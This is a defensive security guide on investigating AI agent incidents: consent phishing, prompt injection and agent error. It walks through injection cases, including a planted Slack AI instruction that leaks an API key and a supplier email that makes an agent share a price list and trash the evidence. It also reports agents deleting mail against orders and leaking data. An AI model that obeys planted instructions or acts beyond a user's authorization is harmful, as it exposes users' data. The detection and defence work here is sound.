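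### Malicious applications

An attacker can also get a token by persuading a user to grant one. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) describes attackers who register an application with a genuine OAuth provider, give it a harmless-looking name and send the target a link. The target signs in on the provider's real login page and approves the request. The application can then read and send mail as that person, and according to the FBI, changing the password doesn't end its access.

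The attackers in this campaign have posed as government officials and journalists since late 2025. The FBI hasn't disclosed who the attackers or their targets are, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are going after prominent individuals through OAuth phishing, FBI warns* (2026), so outsiders can't examine the logs from those cases.

An older attack on Gmail users is better documented. The attacker named an application "Google Docs" and emailed people a link that supposedly opened a shared document. An analyst at SANS, a security training organisation, found that it requested full access to Gmail and to the user's contacts. Anyone who clicked on the application's name on the consent screen could see that the developer wasn't Google.

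Google's *Protecting you against phishing* explains that the application then used each victim's contact list to send the same message to more people. Google stopped the campaign within an hour and estimated that it had affected fewer than 0.1% of its users.

If Dana approved a similar application today, the entry in Google's OAuth log might contain these details, with invented values:

```
event:      authorize
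user:       dana@example.com
app_name:   Google Docs
client_id:  UNKNOWN_CLIENT_ID
scopes:     full access to Gmail; contacts
```

The attacker chooses the application's name but Google issues the client ID, so a well-known name with a client ID that doesn't belong to that product is a strong sign of a malicious application. The scopes can also help identify one, since an application for opening one document doesn't need permission to send mail. If 30 employees authorize the same unknown client ID within a few minutes and their accounts then send similar emails, the attack is probably spreading through their contacts.

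A rule that checks only for mail and file scopes can miss other attacks. Wilkins's *Breaking down a supply chain attack* describes a malicious application called "Privacy Policy Extension" that targeted Chrome extension developers in late 2024. The application requested a scope for the Chrome Web Store, which let the attacker publish altered versions of the developers' extensions. The attack affected more than 2.6 million users.

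A new client ID alone is weak evidence, because employees often try new software. The Hacker News (2026) argues that office workers now see far more legitimate consent requests than OAuth's designers expected, and that the wording can hide how much access a scope gives. "Read your mail", for example, covers every message and attachment the user can open. If Dana approved a genuine meeting assistant, the log could show a new client ID with broad scopes, just as it would for a malicious one.

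Events before the consent may help distinguish the causes. Gmail's log includes the domains of links in messages, so an investigator may find that Dana received an unexpected email with a link shortly before she approved the application. The log would not show the contact if the attacker had used a messaging app, as in the FBI's cases.

The network address is less useful for detecting a malicious application than for detecting a stolen token. A malicious application can use the attacker's servers from its first request, so investigators have no earlier, legitimate pattern to compare the address with. The missing agent trace is also weaker evidence, because the company wouldn't have a trace for a newly approved calendar program either.

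### Prompt injection

Prompt injection requires no stolen token or new application. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated this with Slack AI, a feature that answers users' questions from messages in their workspace. The programmer Simon Willison explains on his weblog how an attacker could plant text in the workspace that Slack AI would treat as an instruction. When a user asked for a stored API key, Slack AI would reply with a false error message and a link. The link's address would contain the key, so clicking it would send the key to the attacker's server.

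PromptArmor's work showed that the leak was possible, but it isn't evidence that an attacker had caused one. Slack responded that the information in one of PromptArmor's videos came from a public channel. Willison thought this missed the point, and he was right, because the user may have been allowed to read the information but hadn't agreed to send it to a stranger.

A general defence is to stop the assistant from putting workspace data into links to outside sites. Deleting the planted message would stop only that one attack.

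An attack like this could leave very little in Slack's log. The user asks a question, the assistant reads messages she has permission to read, and she gets an answer. The data leaves when her browser opens the link, and the request goes to the attacker's server without passing through Slack. The company's records of web traffic may include the link's domain, but a search for messages or files shared with outsiders would find nothing.

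Dana's agent leaves more evidence because it shares a file and sends an email. Even so, the records of the share look much like those of one she wanted. Suppose that on another day she had asked the agent to share the same file with a supplier's accountant:

| Detail | Share Dana asked for | Share from the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Event in Drive's log | `change_user_access` | `change_user_access` |
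| Actor | Dana | Dana |
| Client ID | Her agent's | Her agent's |
| Network address | The agent maker's server | The agent maker's server |
| Matching tool call in the trace | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient | `accounts@supplier.example` | `files@outside.example` |
| Where the recipient came from | Dana's request | The supplier's message |

In both cases the trace and Drive's log agree completely, so comparing them can't show which share Dana wanted. The recipients differ, but either could be a legitimate business contact. The detail in the last row distinguishes the two shares and appears only in the trace, so the next step is to check the trace for where the agent got the address.

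Prompt injection is the likely cause if the outside address appears only in a message that told the agent to share the file. It is much weaker evidence that the agent recently read outside email, since that is its normal work. If the agent removed the supplier's message straight after sharing the file, that also points towards an attack, but an agent that tidies the inbox might move the message to Trash for ordinary reasons.

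Comparing activity across users can reveal an injection even without a trace. If the same supplier message reached 20 employees and six of their agents then shared different files with one new outside address, it probably wouldn't be a coincidence. An investigator would still have to rule out a shared project with a new partner, or a thief who had stolen several tokens.

### Agent error

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. She had given it access to her inbox and asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before doing anything. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that this setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. When the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox, she couldn't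 stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Yue blamed context compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job the agent's software may replace earlier text with a shorter summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said this made the agent lose her instruction to wait. That explanation is plausible, but it is her own account and she wasn't certain of it. She had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and wondered whether she had missed one.

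The same error in Dana's Gmail account would produce hundreds of events with number 13 or 27, under her agent's usual client ID and address. From these alone, an investigator might suspect sabotage. A full trace would show that she had told the agent to wait and had not approved the deletions beforehand. It would also let the investigator check whether any email contained instructions for the agent to delete messages.

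The trace has to keep both the original conversation and the summary that replaced it. If it kept only the summary, the investigator would see an agent cleaning an inbox with no sign that Dana had told it to wait, and the deletions might look authorized.

The agent's own explanation isn't a reliable substitute for the logs. OpenClaw later wrote an apology acknowledging that it had broken Yue's instructions, but a language model can write a convincing apology from the complaint alone, without any record of what caused the mistake.

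### Errors that involve more than one agent

Shane Mac, the head of a technology startup, used two agents made with Grok Bot, a product from SpaceXAI. One could read his bank accounts and the other had access to his company's Slack. His account balances, building costs and regular payments ended up in a company Slack message, according to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, a Wall Street Journal report. Mac learned of it from an employee.

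The published explanations differ. According to Mint, the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote that it had handled "an ambiguous instruction badly". Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the agent that did. It says the second agent chose the executives' channel because the finance agent had "CFO" in its name. Heute also quotes Mac as saying that nobody had asked for the post. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer.

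These accounts could describe different parts of the same failure. The shared computer may have let the information pass between the agents, and the similar names may explain where it went. But it is still unclear whether the agent misunderstood an instruction from Mac or acted without one. The traces from both agents, with any messages between them, could show which happened.

No single service's log would show the whole error. The bank's log would show a permitted read, and Slack's would show, at most, a permitted post under Mac's name. According to Heute, executives could see the information for about two hours. An alert for new recipients or unfamiliar applications would probably not have triggered, because the channel and the agent were known.

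### Errors under a person's name

An agent's mistake can also lead a person to cause the damage. In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The Information reported that the agent then posted a reply without approval. According to Futurism, another employee followed the agent's incorrect advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive data they weren't authorized to view.

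Meta said that the agent had made no technical changes itself and that nobody had mishandled user data. An investigator who searched only for the agent's actions would find a forum post. The change that exposed the data would probably appear under the employee's name, so the investigator would need the forum discussion to connect that change to the agent's post.

Agents that work through a browser create another problem. The Hans India's *AI Agent Leaks Startup’s Confidential Deal* recounts a post by Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho, who received an email from a startup's founder that revealed a rival's offer for the business. A second email, apparently from the founder's "browser AI agent", apologized for the disclosure. Vembu's post is the only evidence for this, and it doesn't establish whether the agent or the founder wrote the first email.

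Gmail's log also might not show whether the founder or the agent typed each email. An agent that uses the founder's signed-in browser doesn't need its own OAuth token, so both emails would probably have the client type `WEB` and no agent's client ID.

Errors like these are common enough to take seriously. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, and its count doesn't show how often agents make mistakes, but the cases suggest that an investigator shouldn't assume an attack whenever an agent causes harm.

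### Comparing the signs

A sign is strong if it is much more common with one cause than with the others or with sanctioned work. Suppose one in 10,000 connector events comes from a stolen token. Of the stolen-token events, 95% have no matching tool call and 90% come from an address the vendor doesn't use. Among all other events, the figures are 5% and 0.1%. The chance that a flagged event comes from a stolen token is then:

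```
no matching call:     0.95  / (0.95  + 499.95)  ≈ 0.2%
unfamiliar address:   0.90  / (0.90  + 10.0)    ≈ 8%
both signs:           0.855 / (0.855 + 0.5)     ≈ 63%
```

A missing call alone is weak evidence here because harmless events far outnumber thefts. The 63% would be too high if harmless events often had both signs, for example after the vendor moved a background job to a new server.

In the table below, "weak" means the sign fits the cause but also fits other explanations. A dash means the sign isn't expected or doesn't help.

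| Sign | Stolen token | Malicious application | Prompt injection | Agent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved client ID, but an address the vendor never uses | Strong | – | – | – |
| Approved client ID, but no matching call in a complete trace | Strong | – | – | – |
| Approved client ID, but no matching call in a trace with gaps | Weak | – | Weak | Weak |
| Counting records before a bulk export | Weak | Weak | – | – |
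| Well-known product name with the wrong client ID | – | Strong | – | – |
| New client ID with broad scopes | – | Weak | – | – |
| Outside text that tells the agent to take the same action | – | – | Strong | – |
| Outside text read shortly before the action | – | – | Weak | Weak |
| Several users' data going to one new recipient | Weak | Weak | Weak | – |
| Action that breaks the user's instruction, with no outside text suggesting it | – | – | – | Strong |
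| Recipient whose name resembles the intended one | – | – | Weak | Weak |
| Deletion of evidence straight after another action | Weak | Weak | Weak | – |
| Bulk deletion | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

A similar name is weak evidence of error because an attacker can register an address that resembles a real contact's.

Some explanations look alike in the service logs, and a trace separates only some of them:

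| Explanations to separate | From service logs alone | With a full agent trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned action or prompt injection | No | Usually, from the request and the content the agent read |
| Prompt injection or agent error | No | Usually, unless the instruction was in an image or another item missing from the trace |
| Sanctioned action or agent error | No | Often, but an ambiguous request may leave doubt |
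| Stolen token or the vendor's background job | Sometimes, from the address | Not if the platform doesn't record background jobs |
| Malicious application or a new legitimate one | Sometimes, from a false name | No, because the company has no trace from either |
| User's own action or a browser agent's | Probably not | Yes, if the trace includes the browser session |

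## Checking an action against the user's request

An investigator with a full trace can usually tell whether Dana wanted the outside share, but no team can read the traces of 10,000 tasks a day, so researchers have built software that automatically compares each tool call with the user's request.

### Two tests

Checking an action against the user's request involves two tests. The request test checks whether the request covers this kind of action. The argument test checks whether the values that determine the action's effect, such as a recipient or a file, came from the user or from content the agent read.

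The argument test depends on provenance, the record of where each value in a tool call came from. For two of the agent's calls on 8 December, it might look like this:

```
send_message
  channel: PURCHASING_CHANNEL_ID   from search_channels
  text:    summary of the emails   from get_thread

share_file
  file_id: PRICE_LIST_ID           from search_files
  email:   files@outside.example   from get_thread
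```

The Slack post passes the request test because Dana asked for a post. The tool call's most important argument is the channel, which determines who can read the summary. Dana didn't name a channel, so the agent looked one up in her company's own Slack. The text came from outside emails because those were what she wanted summarized, so a test that rejected every value from outside would reject the work she asked for.

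The share fails both tests. Dana asked for no sharing, and the address came from the supplier's message.

Neither test is enough alone. If the hidden instruction had made the agent post the summary in a channel with outside members, the post would have passed the request test. *ToolFence* (2026) calls attacks like this, where the tool is allowed but the attacker chooses an argument, "within-tool hijacking". The move to Trash passes the argument test, because its only argument is a message ID that Gmail assigned, but fails the request test, because Dana never asked for it.

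An agent can also legitimately take a decisive value from outside content. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can get the file's ID only by searching, and the ID fills in a detail of the user's task. If the search result also contains a request to send a copy to a stranger, following it would go beyond what the user authorized because it adds a new recipient.

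The paper describes a system, SARA, that enforces this distinction. SARA treats an address in a contact list as ordinary data, but records the same address as part of an outside instruction if it comes with an instruction to forward a report there. SARA keeps that record for the rest of the task, so the outside address would remain untrusted even if Dana's agent saved it as a contact and later read it back.

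Ordinary logs rarely contain the information needed for the argument test. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a flat log may show that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient came from that page.

### A plan made before the agent reads anything

One way to automate the request test is to list what a task should need before outside text can influence that list. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes an audit that does this with an intent graph, a plan of the task's goals and the order in which the agent may pursue them.

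A language model writes the graph once per task. It receives the user's request, the agent's system message (its standing instructions) and the full list of available tools, but nothing the agent has read. For each goal it lists the tools the request plausibly needs. It limits an argument only if the request determines the value, and it sets an order only if one goal needs another's result or the user stated the order. For Dana's request, the graph might be:

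```
goal 1: read unread supplier email
  tools: search_threads, get_thread

goal 2: post the summary in Slack
  tools: send_message
  after: goal 1
```

Ordinary code then compares every call with the graph:

1. It blocks a call if the tool isn't in the plan, or if an earlier goal is incomplete.
2. It flags a call whose arguments break a limit in the plan.
3. It works out which later goals the call would unlock, and blocks the call if they include serious administrative powers. This check never caught a malicious call in Shavit's tests.
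4. After a call fails any of these checks, it flags calls in the next 30 seconds that reuse the same text in their arguments.

The audit would block Dana's agent from sharing the file, sending the email or moving the message to Trash, because none of those tools is in the plan. The hidden instruction can't add them, since the model wrote the plan before the agent opened the message. But the plan doesn't restrict the Slack channel, because Dana didn't name one, so an injection that only changed the channel would pass. This gap is common, as 61% of the goals in Shavit's graphs left the arguments unlimited.

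Shavit tested the audit on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks with planted injections. The test replayed logged runs of GPT-4o, in its version of May 2024, and counted an attack as stopped if the audit would have flagged its first malicious call. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 attacked runs. Shavit used 21 tasks to make design choices and the other 76 for these results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

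| Checks applied | Attack success | Benign tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% (37.6–53.2) | – |
| List of tools | 10.2% (6.8–13.8) | 16.2% (9.6–23.7) |
| Tools and argument limits | 5.5% (3.2–8.0) | 32.9% (23.7–42.5) |
| Full audit | 3.3% (1.7–5.0) | 40.4% (30.7–50.4) |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. Adding the order of goals lowers attack success by only about two points and flags another 7.5% of benign tasks (runs without an attack).

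Many false alarms come from harmless lookups. Dana's agent has to search for a channel before it can post, but the plan above omits `search_channels`, so the audit would block the search. Shavit therefore tried exempting tools that only read the user's own data. This didn't increase the share of attacks that reached their harmful step, because an attack usually does its damage by writing or sending something. Exempting the tool that fetches web pages increased that share by 3.7 points, because an agent can send data out in the address it requests.

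### A second look at flagged calls

A reasoning model, GPT-5.2, then reviews the calls that remain flagged. It receives the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the flagged call, and decides whether that call is a necessary step. It can also run small checks, such as searching the request for a recipient's name.

Shavit measured the review's effect on a version of the audit that had the list of tools, the argument limits and the exemption for lookups, but not the order of goals. The review lowered the share of benign tasks flagged from 27.6% (18.4–38.2) to 21.1% (11.8–30.3), or from 21 to 16 of the 76 test tasks. The improvement is probably real, but small. Although the intervals overlap, they come from the same tasks, and a paired comparison puts the reduction at 6.6 points (1.3–11.8).

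The model cleared 7 of 28 flagged benign calls and none of the 226 flagged harmful ones, so attack success at the harmful step stayed at 5.3% (2.2–8.9). Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

The reviewing model doesn't receive the content the agent read, so an injection can reach it only through the arguments of a call. Without that content, the model also can't carry out the argument test. It could check that the outside address isn't in Dana's request, but not that the address came from a supplier's hidden text.

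A simpler defence performs almost as well as the audit, and Shavit doesn't claim that the audit beats it. AgentDojo includes a tool filter, in which a language model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. On the same 76 tasks, the filter reduced attack success to 6.5% (4.0–9.3) without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed.

### Tracing a call to the text behind it

Software can look for the outside text that led to a particular call, instead of planning the whole task. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this before each call runs.

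At every step, the agent predicts one to three tools that it might use next. The prediction only determines how ActGuard checks the next call and doesn't restrict the agent.

If the agent chooses an unexpected tool, ActGuard retrieves the five most relevant passages from what it has read. It hides each passage in turn and uses a small language model to measure how the choice of tool changes. The score for a passage *s* is:

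```
score(s) = log [ P(chosen tool)   / P(chosen tool without s) ]
         − log [ P(expected tool) / P(expected tool without s) ]
```

ActGuard also adjusts for the length of the tools' names. A positive score means that the passage favours the agent's chosen tool over the expected one.

Suppose Dana's agent reads the supplier's message and proposes `share_file`, although the most likely expected tool was `send_message`. With the hidden instruction included, the small model gives `share_file` a probability of 0.60 and `send_message` 0.20. Without it, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.70. The score is log(30) − log(0.29), or about 4.7 with natural logarithms. This is above the threshold of zero, so ActGuard passes the instruction on for further checking.

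If the agent calls a tool it predicted, ActGuard searches the earlier content for text that resembles the call's arguments. This covers the case that Dana's intent graph would miss. If the supplier's message named a different Slack channel, the search would probably find that name in the message.

In both cases, another language model checks whether the passages contain an injection. If they do, ActGuard hides only those passages and has the agent choose again. Dana's agent could still use the rest of the supplier's message in its summary.

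Wang and colleagues ran agents with ActGuard in place on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which outsiders also give legitimate instructions. AgentDyn has 60 benign tasks and 560 attack cases. The average results across each benchmark were:

| Benchmark and agent | Attack success, without → with | Benign tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% → 0.4% | 67.0% → 68.0% |
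| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% → 2.1% | 46.7% → 48.3% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 26.7% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.4% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 60.0% |

When Wang and colleagues removed the argument search, attack success on one group of AgentDyn tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. A call therefore isn't necessarily safe just because it uses an approved tool.

ActGuard's false alarms are harder to compare with those of the intent-graph audit, because the paper doesn't report how many benign tasks ActGuard interrupts. It reports that, with GPT-5-mini as the checking model, 87.5% of the passages judged malicious were malicious. This figure comes from a benchmark with many attacks, so it would be much lower in a mailbox with few attacks.

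ActGuard's checks also increased the average task time from 54 to 106 seconds and token use by about a quarter. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text. The paper attributes these measurements to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the success rates beside them match those for GPT-4o-mini, so it isn't clear which agent was measured.

### Learning from earlier runs

An agent that does similar work every day leaves a history of normal calls. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) uses that history and examples of attacks to decide which new calls look legitimate.

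Agent-Sentry has the agent report the source of every argument, and whether it copied the value, derived it or made it up. It turns these reports into a graph that links each call to the request or the earlier calls that supplied its values. A new call then goes through up to three checks:

- A classifier, trained on labelled runs, estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It uses 17 features, such as how many sensitive arguments came from outside content. It allows calls below 0.33 and blocks those at 0.66 or above.
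- For calls in between, Agent-Sentry looks up recipients, files and similar values in a list from earlier benign runs. It allows the call only if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
- A language model decides the remaining cases. It reads the request, the call and a short extract of the outside text that supplied a value.

A sensitive argument in Dana's outside share came from an email, so the classifier might block the call immediately. If it didn't, the call would go to the language model because the address is unfamiliar, and the model would find no request to share anything.

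A list of approved recipients would be less reliable. In one benchmark task, the attacker wants the agent to email a woman whom users legitimately email in other tasks, so the list would have to either allow the attack or block legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry can distinguish the attack from legitimate emails because it also checks how her address reached the call.

Sequeira and Iqbal built their own test set of 5,380 runs by seven agents, with 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks. On runs held back from training, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and 3.6% of the benign runs. It blocked 0.6% of the office agent's benign runs and 3.0% of the Slack agent's. Agent-Sentry used the language model to decide only 3.1% of calls, so the checks added an average of 0.07 seconds per run.

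The paper's summary gives a different pair of figures for the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of benign runs allowed. These come from a version that uses rules in place of the trained classifier, and the researchers fitted and tested the rules on the same runs. On unseen runs, the figures were 93.2% and 87.1%, which are a better guide to how this version would handle new work.

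Another weakness is that the agent reports its own sources, so an agent under an attacker's influence might claim that the outside address came from Dana. Agent-Sentry checks whether a value appears in the claimed source and also searches outside content for it, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this only reduces the problem. They also expect Agent-Sentry to miss some attacks that look like ordinary content, such as a fake invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place.

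### Comparing the results

The published attack rates aren't directly comparable, because Agent-Sentry's test included only attacks that had already succeeded. Of attacks that would otherwise succeed, about 7% would get past the full intent-graph audit, about 4% got past ActGuard on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, and about 3% got past Agent-Sentry. The tasks and agents also differed, so these figures don't establish a ranking.

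| | Intent-graph audit | ActGuard | Agent-Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of test | Replayed runs | Live runs | Replayed runs |
| False alarms | 40.4% of benign tasks flagged | 12.5% of reported injections were harmless text | 3.6% of benign runs blocked |
| Added time | About 3.6 seconds per task for the plan, almost none per call | About 52 seconds per task | About 0.07 seconds per run |

Replaying runs has its own bias because the agent can't respond when an action is blocked. Shavit assumes that a blocked attack is over, although a live agent might try another route. But the replay also counts a blocked benign task as a failure, even though the agent might have found another way to finish it.

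### Blocking a call or reviewing it later

To block a call, the software has to run between the agent and the connector. Blocking the call would have kept the price list private, whereas a review ten minutes later would have given the outsider time to copy it. However, a false alarm interrupts someone's work if the check runs before the action, and takes up an investigator's time if it runs afterwards. A company could reasonably block only actions that are hard to undo, such as sharing a file with an outsider, and review the rest.

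The methods also need different records:

| Method | What the company has to record | Use after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-graph audit | The request, system message, list of tools and every call with its arguments | Yes |
| ActGuard | The request, every call, the full text the agent read and its predictions of the next tool | Partly, since hiding text and trying again only helps beforehand |
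| Agent-Sentry | The request, the calls, the source of every argument, the outside text for disputed calls and labelled earlier runs | Yes, if the platform recorded the sources during the run |

None of them can work from Drive's log alone, because it doesn't contain Dana's request.

The intent-graph audit has a privacy advantage over ActGuard, which needs the full text of the emails. The audit doesn't need any email text, so a company that deleted this text from its traces after 90 days could still audit older tasks. The company would have to save the list of tools separately, since some transcripts, such as Claude's, leave out the tool descriptions.

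### From benchmarks to real mailboxes

The strongest results come from agents that were easy to attack. Shavit also tested GPT-5.2 live on ten tasks with two injections each, and none of the 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence. That is too few attacks to show that the agent is safe, because if 14% of attacks succeeded on average, all 20 would still fail about one time in 20. But it does mean that the fall from 45.7% to 3.3% describes protection for an older kind of agent.

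ActGuard's results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raise a similar doubt. Attacks on that agent rarely succeeded even without the defence, and the defence reduced the share of benign tasks the agent completed by ten percentage points. A company might accept that reduction for an agent that can pay invoices, but probably not for one that only drafts summaries.

A method can also perform worse when people phrase their requests differently. When Sequeira and Iqbal trained Agent-Sentry's classifier on their own test set and applied it to the original benchmark tasks, it blocked 35.6% of benign runs, up from 3.6%. Users in those tasks often leave the important details to a file, as in "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill". Sequeira and Iqbal argue that real users would usually name at least one sensitive value. This is plausible for payments, but Dana's request names neither a supplier nor a channel,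 so her work may be more like the tasks that caused the false alarms.

Benchmarks can also count attacks that didn't happen. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) recommends running every test case both with and without its injection, to check whether the benchmark still reports a successful attack when there was no injection. A company that tests a defence on its own agents should do the same, or it may count agent errors as attacks.

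The biggest difference is how rare attacks are. Take the earlier example of 10,000 tasks a day, two of them attacked, and apply Agent-Sentry's results on its own test set:

```
true alerts  = 2 × 0.968              ≈ 1.9
false alerts = 9,998 × 0.036          ≈ 360
precision    = 1.9 / (1.9 + 360)      ≈ 0.5%
```

Checking these alerts at ten minutes each would take the company 60 hours a day. If it instead used Agent-Sentry to block calls, it would interrupt about 360 legitimate tasks a day. A failed request test or argument test is therefore more useful as a second signal about an action that is already serious or unusual than as an alert on its own.

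None of the three papers reports results from a company's real mailboxes. Shavit had access to some internal logs, but they varied too little to test the audit. A company can fill part of this gap by running a method on a few weeks of its own traces, without blocking anything, and counting the false alarms.

### Vague requests

Suppose Dana had written "Deal with my supplier email". Her agent might need to reply to people, which it couldn't do if its plan left out the tool for sending email. But including that tool would let the agent email the Drive link to the attacker, unless the plan also limited the recipients. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't establish who may see the traveller's identity documents. It recommends turning such requests into explicit permissions. Dana's company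 could, for example, let the agent reply to existing suppliers but require her approval before it shares a file.

Agents don't reliably infer the limits of a user's request. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the same emails under two kinds of request. When the user allowed replies, the model replied in over 97% of cases. When the user asked only for a task such as a summary, it still replied about half the time, though it should never have done so.

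A newer model can also treat permission for one action as permission for another. In a second experiment, a colleague's message asked for an internal task the user had authorized and an email to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A similar sentence from Dana could therefore make her agent safer, and would give the request test an explicit rule to check the action against.

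A user's earlier requests can also help clarify a new one. In the same researchers' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 30% of the requests that exceeded its permission when it had no history with the user, and 7% after it had handled some legitimate requests. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36% to 25%. History isn't a complete solution, because an attacker who can influence the early requests may be able to change what later looks normal.

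Some cases can't be settled from the available text. Suppose a supplier's email states that Dana has already agreed to share the price list with an auditor. If the agent can't verify this claim, it has the same information whether the claim is true or false. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that any rule must then treat both cases alike, so more caution blocks more legitimate shares and less caution allows more attacks. Their proof doesn't establish how often such cases occur. In this example, the agent could ask Dana to confirm.

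### A request to follow an email's instructions

If Dana writes "Do what the supplier asks in this email", she gives the supplier's text some of her authority. The request test can then reject almost nothing, and the argument test will show that every value came from outside. *Semantic Overlays* reports that its defence failed in this situation because the model followed the steps in a document when instructed to. It compares this to a server running code sent by a stranger. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes such unconditional requests from SARA's intended scope.

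A narrower request is much easier to check. "Send the signed form to the address in the supplier's email" specifies the action and the file, so only the recipient comes from the email. The request test would still reject an attempt to share the price list.

For the broad version, the answer depends on whether Dana could see the instruction. If she could read the email's request for the price list and told the agent to do what the email said, her own request arguably covered the share, even if she later regretted it. If the instruction was hidden, she can't have meant to include it, and the share is better counted as attacker-driven. A text-only trace may not show which words were visible, so an investigator should also check the original message's formatting.

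The software can't reliably judge whether an action matches the user's request. A sensible policy would let the agent carry out routine steps from an email but require approval for anything that exposes data to a new outsider or widens future access, whatever the original request said.

### Standing tasks

Dana might instead schedule the supplier summary for eight o'clock every morning. Each run then begins without a new request, and she may not be there to answer a question. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents that fixes the available tools, the number of steps and the form of the result in advance for a scheduled digest. For Dana's summary, the agent could have tools for reading mail and posting in one named channel, but none for sharing files.

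Both tests can use the saved task in place of a fresh request. The company can then have someone review an intent graph once and reuse it every morning, instead of relying on a model to write a new plan each time. The repeated runs would also give Agent-Sentry the kind of history it learns from.

Permission can become outdated. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes using a long-lasting authorization from the user to issue a short-lived one for each run, after the software has fetched the organisation's current policy. If Dana's company banned external sharing on Monday, Tuesday's summary would run under the new rule. The trace has to record which versions of the task and policy applied to each run. Otherwise, an investigator might judge a March action by a rule from June.

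The tests also depend on the saved task being genuine. An attacker with access to Dana's account could edit the task to include a daily share with an outside address, and each share would then match the request. Shavit simulated a related attack, in which another person takes over a session and makes new requests, and found that the audit detected it no better than chance. A change to a saved task should therefore trigger its own alert if it adds a recipient or a new kind of action. The company should then confirm the change with Dana through a channel that her agent can't use.

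## Investigating an alert and undoing the damage

Dana's company collects its logs at 09:20 on 8 December, and a minute later Rule 1 fires. Her agent has shared the price list with an address the company has never dealt with, shortly after reading outside email. Finding the cause could take hours, and the outsider may already be reading the price list, so the investigator deals with the exposure first.

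### Closing the share

Drive's log shows that access changed at 09:14:27, but not who has access now. Google's *Take action based on search results* describes how to check current access in the security investigation tool, which some editions of Workspace include. The investigator selects the file in a Drive log search and chooses "Audit File Permissions". One tab lists the people who can open the file, and another shows its link settings. If the company doesn't have the tool, Dana can open the file's sharing box instead.

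The outside address is still there. The investigator takes a screenshot and removes the address at 09:24, before knowing why the agent added it. If the share turns out to be legitimate, Dana can restore it in a minute.

### Saving the evidence

The investigator then copies the full agent trace to a restricted store and asks Dana not to delete the chat, because deleting it could remove its content from the platform's export.

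The supplier's message is in Dana's Trash, where Gmail keeps it for 30 days unless someone deletes it sooner. The investigator saves the original with its headers and formatting, because a text-only copy may not show which words were hidden. If the company uses Vault, Google's product for retaining and searching data, a hold on Dana's mail prevents Gmail from purging it.

Slack's retention settings determine whether it keeps earlier versions of edited messages. Slack runs its deletions once a day, so shortening a retention period during an investigation could destroy evidence by the next morning.

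### From the alert to a verdict

By 11:00 the remaining records have arrived, and the investigator can combine them:

| Time (UTC) | Agent trace | Service logs |
|---|---|---|
| 07:48:12 | – | Gmail: the supplier's message arrives |
| 09:13:58 | Dana asks for the summary | – |
| 09:14:09 | Reads the supplier's message | – |
| 09:14:21 | Searches Drive for "price list" | Drive, 09:14:22: search |
| 09:14:26 | Shares the price list | Drive, 09:14:27: the outsider gains access |
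| 09:14:30 | Emails the link | Gmail, 09:14:31: message sent |
| 09:14:35 | Moves the supplier's message to Trash | Gmail, 09:14:36: message moved to Trash |
| 09:14:40 | Posts the summary | Slack, 09:14:41: message sent |
| 09:16:50 | – | Drive: the outsider opens the price list |
| 09:17:22 | – | Drive: the outsider copies it to another organisation |
| 09:24:05 | – | Drive: the investigator removes the outsider's access |
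| 09:52:10 | – | Drive: the agent's client ID reads a file |

**Was there a matching tool call?** The trace has a call with the same file ID and address one second before Drive's entry. This makes it very unlikely that Dana shared the file by hand. It also makes a stolen token or a malicious application unlikely, because neither would normally leave a call in her agent's trace. But an intruder in Dana's account on the agent platform would leave one, so the investigator phones her and asks whether she started a job shortly after ten, Berlin time. She did. If she hadn't, an intruder would have become the leading explanation.

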